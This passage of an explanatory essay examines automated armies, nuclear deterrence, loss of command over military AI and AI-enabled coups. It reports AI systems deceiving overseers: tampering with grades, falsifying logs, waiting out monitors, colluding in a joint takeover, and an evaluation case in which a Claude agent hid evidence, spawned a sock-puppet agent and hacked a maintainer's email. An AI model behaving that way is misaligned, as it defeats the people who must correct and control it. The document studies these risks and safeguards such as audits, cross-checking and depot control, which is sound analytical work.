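The leader's advantage would also shrink once its growth reached a physical limit. Shulman puts humanity's energy use at roughly 10 trillion watts and the sunlight reaching Earth at about 200,000 trillion. If machines captured 5 to 10 percent of that sunlight, energy use could rise 1,000- to 2,000-fold, which is ten or eleven doublings. At one doubling every three months, the leader would reach that limit in less than three years, and a follower 12 months behind would reach it a year later. The leader would have to use its advantage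 before the follower caught up, expand into space or accept a rival of equal strength.

### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that a lead in robots would become impossible to challenge. A nuclear-armed state that is losing a conventional war can still threaten to destroy its enemy's cities. To escape that threat, the state with the lead would have to find and destroy missile launchers and submarines before they fired, then shoot down any missiles launched by those it missed.

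Suppose the weaker state has 200 warheads and the leader has the same chance of stopping each one, whether before launch or in flight.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Warheads that arrive on average | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% |

The last column assumes that successes and failures are independent, but one software fault or one undiscovered submarine could let many warheads through together. The leader also could not rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy, so it would have to trust a system tested only in parts. A government would probably not accept an 18 percent chance of losing a city, even if it might accept losing 10,000 drones.

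People who think automated forces could dominate can answer that these odds reflect present-day defences. An economy 1,000 times as large could fill the oceans with sensors and build thousands of interceptors for every warhead. Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that distrustful powers might build up their industry so they could "neutralize any attack from their rivals", and that a major power left out of the expansion would be "helpless". But the weaker state would see these defences being built and could make more warheads, hide them better or prepare to launch at the first warning. Preparing to launch that quickly would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

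The war in Ukraine provides evidence on only a small part of this question. Ukraine has struck Russia's Ukrainka air base, which is more than 6,000 kilometres from Kyiv and houses bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. But parked aircraft are the easiest part of a nuclear force to find, so such attacks are little evidence that submarines are vulnerable. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine hit Moscow and St Petersburg. Nuclear weapons may therefore protect a state from conquest but not from attacks by thousands of drones.

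A heavily automated army could plausibly defeat a country with few drones and no nuclear weapons, especially in open terrain. Dominance that no country could contest would also require the industrial explosion and a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack. Nothing built by 2026 comes close to either.

A lead could also make a country more cautious. Shulman told Patel that a country one or two years ahead could delay building robot armies that might overthrow its own society. If its rivals were only months behind, its leaders might have those armies built before anyone knew whether they would obey.

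## Whether commanders would stay in control

Some people worry that leaders might build robot armies before anyone knows whether the robots would obey. A common answer is that armies will not field weapons they cannot control, because a general has more to lose than almost anyone from a weapon that ignores orders.

Taken literally, the claim is already false. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and a mine stays active after the soldiers who laid it have left. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 as completely beyond their operators' control. One of them killed three civilians, but none could attack the army that launched it, because each had a limited range and could explode only once. Such limits would not contain a force that stayed in the field for months, replaced its own losses and chose its own missions. For that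 kind of force, staying in control has to mean that commanders could direct it throughout and stop it if they changed their minds.

### Five conditions of command

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) separates command, which sets the aim and the starting conditions, from control, which adjusts them as the situation changes. A commander who sends a drone with no data link to search a valley has commanded it but no longer controls it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to overcome obstacles, and parts whose goals fit those of the whole. For an army, these requirements amount to roughly five conditions.

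| Condition | What secures it in a human army | What would replace it in an automated one |
|---|---|---|
| Orders arrive | Radios, messengers and deputies who can take over | Encrypted links and instructions stored before launch |
| The force understands them | Shared training, and officers who ask questions | Training on examples, and software that restates the order |
| The force carries them out | Loyalty, habit and fear of punishment | Training and tests before deployment |
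| Reports are truthful | Many witnesses with different interests | Sensors, logs and other AI systems |
| Someone outside can stop the force | Other units, and control of pay, food and ammunition | Shut-off codes, and control of power and ammunition |

Human armies often fall short on all five, so an automated force could be an improvement without being perfect. It would not get drunk or loot a village out of anger. Orders might also get through more reliably, because software can pass on an order word for word through ten levels of command.

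Truthful reporting matters most for control, because commanders learn from reports whether their orders were received and what happened as a result. A colonel who falsely reports a victory has to keep hundreds of soldiers quiet, and a neighbouring unit may still contradict him. In an automated force, one model might steer the robots, sort their video and write the summary, so a single fault could corrupt all the evidence. Independent sensors would help if the same model did not also interpret their readings.

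### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an American researcher who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings, has described in detail how all five conditions could fail together. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* begins with a world in which AI systems already run factories and data centres, write most computer code and would fight any war, but nothing terrible has happened. He expects very many systems, each doing useful work that few people can follow, rather than one scheming machine among people who understand everything else.

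People who cannot follow an AI system's work have to judge it by results. An officer may not understand why 10,000 drones moved as they did, but can see whether they held the city. Training then rewards whatever makes the measured result look good, which can include tampering with the measurement. Christiano's examples include flattering the person who gives the score, writing false logs and taking over the server that holds the evidence. In the most extreme case, AI systems acting together leave people unable to correct the score. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 are evidence that training can produce the underlying habit of doing whatever the grader will reward. Christiano also considers a second possibility, in which a system with some unrelated goal behaves well in training so that training will not change it.

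Next, machines take over the monitoring and the fighting, because people are too slow for either. By then AI systems acting together could probably overpower humanity. Christiano expects this even in his optimistic futures, where the systems would not try to take over. His main concern is whether people have good grounds to trust the systems before depending on them.

The last step is joint failure. One misbehaving system is usually a small problem, since others will report or stop it. But systems trained in similar ways may share a flaw, and misbehaving may start to benefit them all at the same time. Christiano compares this to a coup, in which officers stay loyal if they expect the others to, but may join if they expect a rebellion. Suppose a country has 100 military AI systems. If any 60 could seize power together, a revolt by ten would fail and the rest would have no reason to join, but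 if ten were enough, the revolt would succeed. A war could trigger a joint failure, because people would be slower to notice strange behaviour and less able to respond to it.

Christiano calls these conclusions speculative, and in the talk he put their likelihood at tens of percent. He also thinks that removing almost any single step would still leave some risk. That is harder to accept for the joint failure, because he says a lone rebel would normally lose.

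### The automated army in his 2021 story

Christiano's 2021 short story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* applies the argument to an army. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and the Pentagon uses AI to help decide which to buy. Nobody can predict how a war would go if each side tries to shoot down billions of drones, so officials rely on elaborate war games, in which American cities stay safe.

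In one of these games, the drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications coming out of it, so that everything looks fine. Officials find out and fix the problem. They check satellites and other indicators instead of relying on messages from the city, and if someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others can see it. They also penalise any system whose apparent success later turns out to be false.

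Each repair works, but the systems doing the checking grow as complicated as those they check. The army becomes "incomprehensible even to the humans in charge of it", because automated offices buy its weapons from automated contractors. Leaders could still shut everything down, but they would give up their military power unless China did the same, and their own AI systems can show them forecasts of what would follow. Much later, machines disable the sensors without leaving a trace in any report, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

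In Christiano's story, AI is harder to align with human aims than he expected, society handles it more competently, and the result is worse. He put each of these at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of what he thought likely, so the story is not his forecast. It is useful because nobody in it does anything stupid, and each step follows from the apparent success of the one before, as with the Patriot's automatic mode.

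### His warning in November 2026

Christiano is now much more worried about the near future. In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

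Days later, Christiano gave shorter-term figures in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of a takeover within a year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He also saw about a one-in-three chance that, if developers did not slow down, they would build superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within that year.

These are one expert's judgements, and there is no data from which to calculate them. Bengio and colleagues found in February that experts disagreed widely, with some considering such outcomes implausible and others thinking human extinction was possible. Bengio's group judged that AI systems could not yet operate independently for long enough to escape control. Christiano's estimate is newer, and he based it partly on what he called an extremely alarming trajectory over the previous three to six months.

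His scenario has also changed to one that military caution would do little to prevent. In the story, society automates over years and the army gradually becomes incomprehensible. In the interview, he worries about AI systems becoming uncontrollable during a rapid burst of progress inside AI companies, perhaps before any army has automated much.

### Military discipline and rivalry

Armies have better habits for handling dangerous equipment than most organisations. They inspect weapons, rehearse failures and punish people who break the rules. They also report bad results. According to Military Strategy Magazine, experiments with staff officers at the US Army War College found that language models could not calculate reliably, had no dependable long-term memory and did not really reason about geography. After the Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, American commanders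 kept strict limits on it for more than a decade. On this evidence, a general who saw machines ignoring orders would withdraw them.

The usual reply is that rivalry will wear this caution down. Hill and Gerras (2024), of the Army War College, expect Russia and China to share some Western concerns about machines that make lethal decisions, but to set those concerns aside for fear of falling behind. They quote Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that armies do not necessarily want to take people out of the loop, but competition pushes them to. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, warns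 that the same pressure can make an institution less tolerant of deep evaluation.

This pressure to skip tests is stronger the faster forces grow. An army that spent six months on testing would face a rival with 1.4 times its force if output doubles every year, which a careful army might accept, but four times its force if output doubles every three months. Rivalry is therefore a weak excuse for skipping tests at the pace of Ukraine's recent drone production, but it would be a strong one during an industrial explosion, when commanders would have the most to fear from a disobedient force.

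Competition also favors some kinds of obedience. An army whose robots wandered off or attacked each other would lose battles, so competition should remove faults that show up in ordinary fighting. It is much less likely to remove a fault that would appear only once, under conditions that no exercise had reproduced.

### Whether early failures would give a warning

Machines that were going to fail badly would probably fail in small ways first. Christiano agrees, and expects both striking laboratory demonstrations and some strange behaviour in real use. At the Hinton Lectures he described a case from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by Britain's AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second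 agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

This is good evidence that an AI agent can deceive its human overseer to complete an assigned task. It also supports the optimists' view, because people found out what the agent had done.

How developers respond to such a discovery may matter more than the discovery itself. Christiano says that if they simply penalise the behaviour, the system may learn to stop misbehaving, or it may learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people can detect and correct. He does not know which is more likely.

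A system that weighed its chance of success against the penalty for failure, like the model that files false reports when the penalty is too small, would wait longer as the penalty rose. If a successful trick earned 1 point and a failed one lost 99, the system would wait until its chance of success was above 99 percent. Heavier penalties therefore make misbehaviour rarer, which is good if the system never gets such a chance, but the first attempt people see could be one they can no longer stop.

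A record without incidents could then mean either that the machines were loyal or that they were waiting for a chance to disobey, and exercises could not show which if the machines could recognise a test. Christiano's argument implies a partial remedy. Developers could keep some failures out of training and use them only as evidence, so that an army would still learn how often its machines misbehave, but this would leave known faults uncorrected for longer.

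### Whether different systems would check each other

An army could also buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, take the idea from artillery, where a gun fires only after two independent calculations of its aim agree. The AI systems would all analyse the same problem. If they agreed, their plan would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, people would investigate. The method doesn't require an explanation of how any of the systems reasoned, but it would miss a mistake they all made.

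Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

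Reading a model's internal activity instead of its answers does not solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tried both methods on 15 open models from five families. Pairs of internal readings wrongly agreed on 9.1 percent of false claims, compared with 13.3 percent for pairs of written answers. The readings did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the answers.

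Suppose two systems check targets and each misses 10 percent of the wrong ones. If *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is:

**0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9**

| Correlation between mistakes | Wrong targets that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.25 | about 33 |
| 0.77 | about 79 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

When two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the second still catches two thirds of what the first misses. Buying from several developers is therefore worthwhile, though it protects an army less than it would if the errors were independent.

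These studies found shared mistakes on quiz questions, forecasts and factual claims, but none tested whether models would join one another in resisting people. The joint failure Christiano describes requires systems with similar motives. Leading developers use similar training methods, so their systems could plausibly have similar motives, but the one attempt to find in Olmo 3 the growing reward-seeking seen in o3 failed. An army could reduce its exposure by including checks that don't depend on such training, such as a conventional radar, a program with fixed rules or a soldier with binoculars.

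### Keeping the means to disarm the machines

The most practical safeguard is for people to physically control the ammunition, fuel and electricity, because they could then cut off a force that disobeyed orders without having to understand the machines. Ukraine has this safeguard without having planned it, because its drones need people to charge their batteries and fit their explosives. If those people stopped work, most of the drones would be useless within hours. The need for this labour also keeps an automated force from growing quickly, so an army that automated its depots would remove both the safeguard and the limit on growth.

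Designers could make a force's permission to fight expire unless a person renews it, but both short and long intervals carry risks. If permission lasts one day, an enemy could disarm the whole force by jamming its links for a day, while a 30-day permission would let a force that has stopped obeying fight on for a month. A rival would also search for any shut-off code, so generals would press for longer intervals and fewer codes. Guarded depots avoid some of these problems because jamming has no effect on physical locks.

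The safeguard also works only if someone decides to use it in time. Christiano warned in Toronto that an AI system resisting a government could recruit human allies and spread confusion about what was happening (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous machine or a government abusing its power, and the guards at an ammunition depot would face the same doubt. In wartime, disarming the machines could also mean losing the war, so leaders would want to be nearly certain before they acted, but most of their evidence would come from the machines.

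Physical control could still help. It would work best if an army decided in peacetime when to use it and rehearsed it regularly with real units. Rivals could also agree to keep people in charge of their depots, so that neither side gained an advantage in speed. Inspectors could verify that a depot was staffed much more easily than they could check code.

### Losing control slowly

The section so far has covered sudden loss of control, in which machines stop obeying. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control and distinguish it from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own decisions stop mattering. This can happen even if the machines keep obeying. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control gradually, to AI far less capable than superintelligence, and at one level while keeping it at another. For example, a general might still choose which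 province to attack but no longer have any real say in how the attack is carried out.

Hill and Blair describe how this could happen to capable officers. They expect advanced AI to propose plans that break every rule an officer has learned and still work. In 1863 General William Sherman thought Ulysses Grant's plan to take Vicksburg was reckless, but he carried it out because he knew and trusted Grant, and it succeeded. A commander who receives an equally strange plan from software does not know the software the way Sherman knew Grant. The software can explain the plan, but the explanation may be a plausible story that has little to do with how the plan was calculated.

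Deferring to the software can be the sensible choice each time. Suppose a commander faces 100 yes-or-no decisions and would get 80 right alone, while the software gets 95 right and the two make mistakes independently. On average they disagree 23 times, and the software is right in 19 of those cases. The commander is right in the other 4, but cannot tell in advance which those are. A commander who always defers makes 5 mistakes instead of 20, but no longer affects any decision. More time to review each target would not help an officer who cannot judge the plan at all.

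*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* points out that an AI agent that chooses which sources to consult gains some power over a commander's decision, because it determines what the commander knows. If the agent never queries the unit that has seen civilians near a bridge, the commander can review the proposed strike in good faith and still approve it.

Scharre illustrates what armies could lose with the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and correctly treated the report as a false alarm. He could overrule the system because he had his own idea of what a nuclear war would look like. An officer who had learned about war only from the software's summaries might have had no reason to doubt the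 report.

A slow loss of control is more plausible than a sudden one, because it requires only better software and busy officers. The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described in Gaza already resemble it. A slow loss is also easier to reverse while some people can still do the work themselves. An army could have part of its staff plan each operation without the software and compare the results, but that would take time and trained people, which the software was meant to save. If the army stopped training such planners, it could still switch the software off, but nobody would be able to run the campaign without it.

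## What automated forces would change in domestic politics

Even if automated forces always obeyed orders, a country would still have to decide whose orders they follow, because a ruler could use them against parliament, the courts or the voters. Until now, a ruler who tried this has needed many soldiers and police officers to cooperate.

### Why rulers have needed people who could refuse

A president who wants to close a parliament or clear a square of protesters needs people to drive the trucks, guard the doors and, if the crowd stays, decide whether to shoot. In a coup, a small group seizes power illegally, usually with soldiers, whereas in a self-coup a leader already in office illegally removes the limits on their own power. Grewal (2024) points out in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* that the danger in a self-coup is an army that obeys a civilian too readily, so training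 soldiers to respect civilian control is not enough.

Autocrats threatened by mass protests often cannot count on their armies. BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator’s Endgame* examines 40 such cases. The army cracked down on the protests in 19, shifted its loyalty in 15 and staged a coup in 6. When it shifted its loyalty, the ruler usually lost power within a year.

### The night of 3 December 2024 in Seoul

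South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the authority to end it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how two colonels slowed the operation. Helicopters carrying special forces needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's permission to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because he was not given a clear purpose for the flights, which delayed them by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. When the lawmakers voted to end martial law at 01:02, the soldiers had not fired at anyone.

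Most of these refusals were partial. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but refused to have lawmakers arrested. One army corps stayed in its barracks after its legal director called the order illegal, while others sent troops. General Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, told lawmakers that he had withheld live ammunition and instructed his soldiers not to drag anyone out of the chamber, according to The Washington Times (2024). But he had sent the soldiers, and in September 2026 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison. Four other commanders received 10 to 18 years, as The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports.

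Vague orders made it easier to hesitate. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) says field commanders received broad instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly", without rules on the use of force. Citizens also blocked the soldiers, and lawmakers pushed their way in, so refusal was only one reason the self-coup failed. Still, if troops had sealed the building at 23:00, they would probably have prevented the vote.

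Yoon had earlier found people willing to fly drones secretly over Pyongyang, in October 2024. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for ordering the flights, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Prosecutors said he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. A secret drone flight takes far fewer people than occupying a parliament, so fewer people have a chance to refuse. If machines could occupy a parliament, a ruler might need just as few people to do that.

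### Three routes to power without soldiers' consent

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risks from AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

**Loyalty to one leader.** An army could openly build machines that put one person's orders first. This might not raise suspicion, because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority if they conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

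Machines could appear to obey the army while secretly obeying someone else, most likely the head of the AI company that made them. Today that person would need skilled employees to build in the secret loyalty, and one of them might reveal it. If AI systems did the company's research, its head could tell them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. By the time the army tested its robots, the original tampering might have happened several generations earlier.

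A few officials or executives might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. They could use it to hack the army's machines, to plan a conventional coup or to design and build weapons in secret. A secret build-up could succeed even if the army had automated very little.

These scenarios require AI well beyond what existed when Forethought published them in April 2025. The first two also require robots that can replace soldiers, and neither army in Ukraine has enough of those to do without people. But plotters would not need to automate a whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

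### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a ruler orders 30 units to seize the capital, and each has a 90 percent chance of complying. If the units are human and decide independently, the chance that all 30 comply is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If the units are machines that run the same model and react identically, that chance is 90 percent.

This comparison makes human soldiers look like a much better safeguard because it assumes that the ruler needs every unit. If 24 of the 30 are enough, the ruler would get them 97 percent of the time with independent human units, more often than with machines.

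It also assumes that soldiers ignore one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh found the opposite in *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with people involved in coups and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He describes a coup as a coordination game in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Few officers want to fight their own army and nobody wants to be on the losing side, so they back whichever side they expect to win, even if they dislike it.

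This explains why plotters seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won. It also fits the success rates by rank, since a general can more easily persuade other officers that the outcome is settled. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* cites Singh's finding that almost 70 percent of coups led by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40 percent of those led by majors and colonels and under 30 percent of those led by lower ranks.

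The stronger side can also lose because of expectations. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), the plotters in Moscow in August 1991 had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters but called off their attack on parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey. In Tunisia, the army helped put down a revolt in 2008 but refused to fire on protesters in 2011. *The Army's Decision to Repress* attributes the refusal to the balance of power on the streets, which had made it safer for the army to side with the population.

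In a simple model, the ruler looks likely to win in 87 percent of cases, and each unit then has a 99 percent chance of complying. In the other 13 percent, the ruler looks likely to lose, and each unit has only a 30 percent chance of complying. On average, a unit still complies 90 percent of the time.

| Units | Chance that all 30 comply | Chance that at least 24 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Human, deciding independently | 4% | 97% |
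| Human, following the expected winner | 64% | 87% |
| Machines that react identically | 90% | 90% |

Human units remain the better safeguard if the ruler needs all of them, but their advantage is much smaller than in the first calculation. If the ruler needs only 24, there is little difference. How willing a typical unit is to carry out the order then matters more than how many units decide separately.

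Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing beliefs. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers had a good chance of winning over the undecided until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a television station and declared victory, but crowds surrounded their tanks after the president addressed the nation through a mobile phone. The events in Seoul also support Orbach's view, because the military lawyers who objected cited the constitution and the law. Human refusals probably depend both on beliefs and on expectations about who will win, so they are not independent of each other.

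The 10 percent chance of refusal for machines also needs correcting. Thirty copies of a model in different streets would receive different information, and some might refuse while others complied. More importantly, a ruler could test the model beforehand. A president who asks generals whether they would arrest the opposition risks a leak, but one with a private copy of the army's model could give it that order in 1,000 simulations and have engineers retrain it until it complied. The chance of refusal would then offer little protection.

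Automated units could also change what human soldiers do during a coup. On episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that a coup could succeed if a tenth of the force was loyal to it and the other 90 percent stayed passive. If robots already held the parliament and the television stations, human officers who might have resisted would have good reason to think they had lost. If everyone knew that the machines would refuse to take part, officers could be more willing to resist, because they would expect the coup to fail.

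### Shulman's dilemma

Carl Shulman, who made the case for a runaway military lead, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours agreed that it would be dangerous for a whole army of machines to follow one general's instructions, and that the machines should therefore refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must. But a ruler could respond by having the machines reprogrammed, so Shulman argued that they must also prevent illegal attempts to change them.

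The better a machine can prevent a tyrant from overriding its refusals, the harder it is for anyone else to correct its mistakes. If it has learned a mistaken interpretation of the law, for example, it may treat an engineer who comes to repair it as part of a plot.

The machines would also have to judge who was in the right. Shulman gives the example of Latin American crises in which the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court was divided and the army chose a side. In Seoul, the president had the power to declare martial law in a real emergency. The Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses before it ruled that he had misused that power (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*), whereas a robot at the bridge would have had minutes to decide.

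Some orders that night were easier to judge. All seven members of one command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. A short list of forbidden acts, such as stopping a legislature from meeting, would cover many of the clearest cases without requiring a machine to decide questions of constitutional law.

Machines that do nothing when the law is in dispute may or may not protect democracy, depending on who needs to act. In Seoul, hesitation helped the lawmakers, because they needed only enough time to vote. If plotters already held the parliament, it would help them instead. In Davidson's scenario, the loyal tenth of the machines wins because the others stand still.

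Designers could ease the dilemma by letting people decide whether to reprogram a machine. Suppose a machine accepted new rules only with digital signatures from four of five officials, chosen by different institutions. If each official independently had a 50 percent chance of giving in to pressure, a ruler would get enough signatures about 19 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if one official held the only key. The machine would need only to check signatures, not to assess motives. But if each official were reachable only 90 percent of the time in a war, legitimate repairs would fail to get enough signatures about 8 percent of the time. A ruler who had appointed all five officials would face little resistance, and an engineer with physical access might replace the computer that checked the signatures.

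AI companies have begun to write rules about illegitimate power into their models' instructions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage in Anthropic's constitution for Claude that compares the model to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". The passage tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But *Claude's constitution* covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. A coup would also put illegitimate people in charge of the model, and *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* says it is extremely unclear how Claude should act in that situation.

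### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Shulman wants the rules for military machines to require broad support, such as a supermajority, so that no party can decide alone whom the army obeys. He compares this to the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both main parties. But a small group could block an urgent correction, and a party that won a supermajority could rewrite the rules by itself. Even if parties agree that machines must not attack peaceful protesters, they may disagree about whether a particular protest is peaceful.

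Rules are of little use unless rivals can check that the machines follow them. In a joint audit, experts from different parties would examine the same model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with a limited form of hidden loyalty. Black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question a model and read its answers, missed the loyalty. Searching the training data worked better and found poisoned examples even when they made up a small share of the data, which in the tests went as low as about 3 percent. Auditors would therefore need to see training data that armies and suppliers prefer to keep secret.

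An audit also covers only one version of a model. Forethought proposes storing a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the numbers that make up the model, in several safe places. Any change to the model would change the code, so inspectors could detect a secret replacement, but legitimate updates would change it too. An army that retrained its machines every week would need a new audit every week. Otherwise, inspectors would get used to approving changes they had not examined.

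Buying from several suppliers would keep one company from controlling the whole force. Forethought warns that this fails if all the suppliers design their machines with AI from the same developer, because one hidden loyalty could then spread to every product. Even independent suppliers involve a trade-off. If each has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises from 5 percent with one supplier to 23 percent with five. Each of the five would control only a fifth of the force, but that could be enough if the rest stayed passive. Several suppliers therefore make a country safer only if the other machines, or people, would act against the disloyal ones.

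A country could also keep part of its force human. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, leaving human troops to handle any domestic uprising. Ordinary people could see when a government broke this rule, because armed robots would be facing a crowd. But a ruler could try to get around the rule by describing opponents as agents of a foreign power. Yoon accused the opposition parties of anti-state activities when he declared martial law.

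A small human force might also be too weak to check a ruler, or the ruler might easily fill it with supporters. The German research institute GIGA warns that partisan networks in South Korea's security forces could still erode the country's democracy. Human troops would be a stronger check if they also controlled something the machines needed, such as ammunition.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many of the people who might seize power may be opportunists, who would act only if a chance to succeed arose. Dismantling safeguards would also take time and alert opponents. These are good reasons to adopt imperfect safeguards early, but they are weaker in a war, when a leader could present removing the safeguards as a military necessity.

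### What might still restrain a ruler

Sceptics can argue that the army was never the only obstacle to a dictator. *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (Delury, 2025) credits the country's institutions with defeating Yoon. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, and he has appealed. The sentences he and his commanders received should frighten anyone a future president asks for help, including the people who program and command automated forces.

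Legal checks are slow, however, and someone has to enforce them. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon 111 days after it received the case, long after the troops had withdrawn. Yoon gave way within hours of parliament's vote, but a ruler whose machines surrounded the parliament and the court could ignore both. Legal restraint depends partly on soldiers' restraint, so it would be weaker if machines replaced the soldiers.

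A more independent check is economic, because even a ruler with a fully automated army would still need people to run the hospitals, repair the power grid and pay taxes. Davidson told AXRP that one military government in Ghana had to hand power back because so much of society refused to cooperate. Violence does not reliably remove this problem. BTI Blog found that the ruler fell in 12 of the 19 cases in which the army cracked down on protesters.

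Davidson expects advanced AI to weaken this check as well, by replacing the workers who might strike. Replacing them would take far more automation than replacing soldiers, so a ruler could have an automated army long before an automated economy. But a government might stop depending on its citizens' taxes sooner. Forethought compares AI to oil, because a state that earns most of its money from a few AI companies may have less reason to keep voters content. Many of the rulers who fell despite a crackdown also lost power because of pressure from people inside their own regimes, and machines could replace some of those people.

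Rival agencies are another possible check. In Seoul, the deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help with arrests even after Yoon telephoned him. If the army, the police and the intelligence service each had their own machines and commanders, a plotter would have to win over or defeat several forces. But the agencies could also fight one another, and a shared supplier or security flaw would make them all vulnerable at once.

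Forethought proposes a way to keep many people making decisions without a large human army. Each junior officer would control a small group of machines, and a general could command the machines only through these officers. A force of 30,000 robots in groups of 100 would need 300 officers. They would still watch one another and try to guess who was winning, as Singh's soldiers did, but a ruler would again have to persuade people. Against a foreign enemy, this arrangement would be slower than direct command, so generals would press for a way to bypass the officers in wartime, and a president planning a self-coup would want to use it too.
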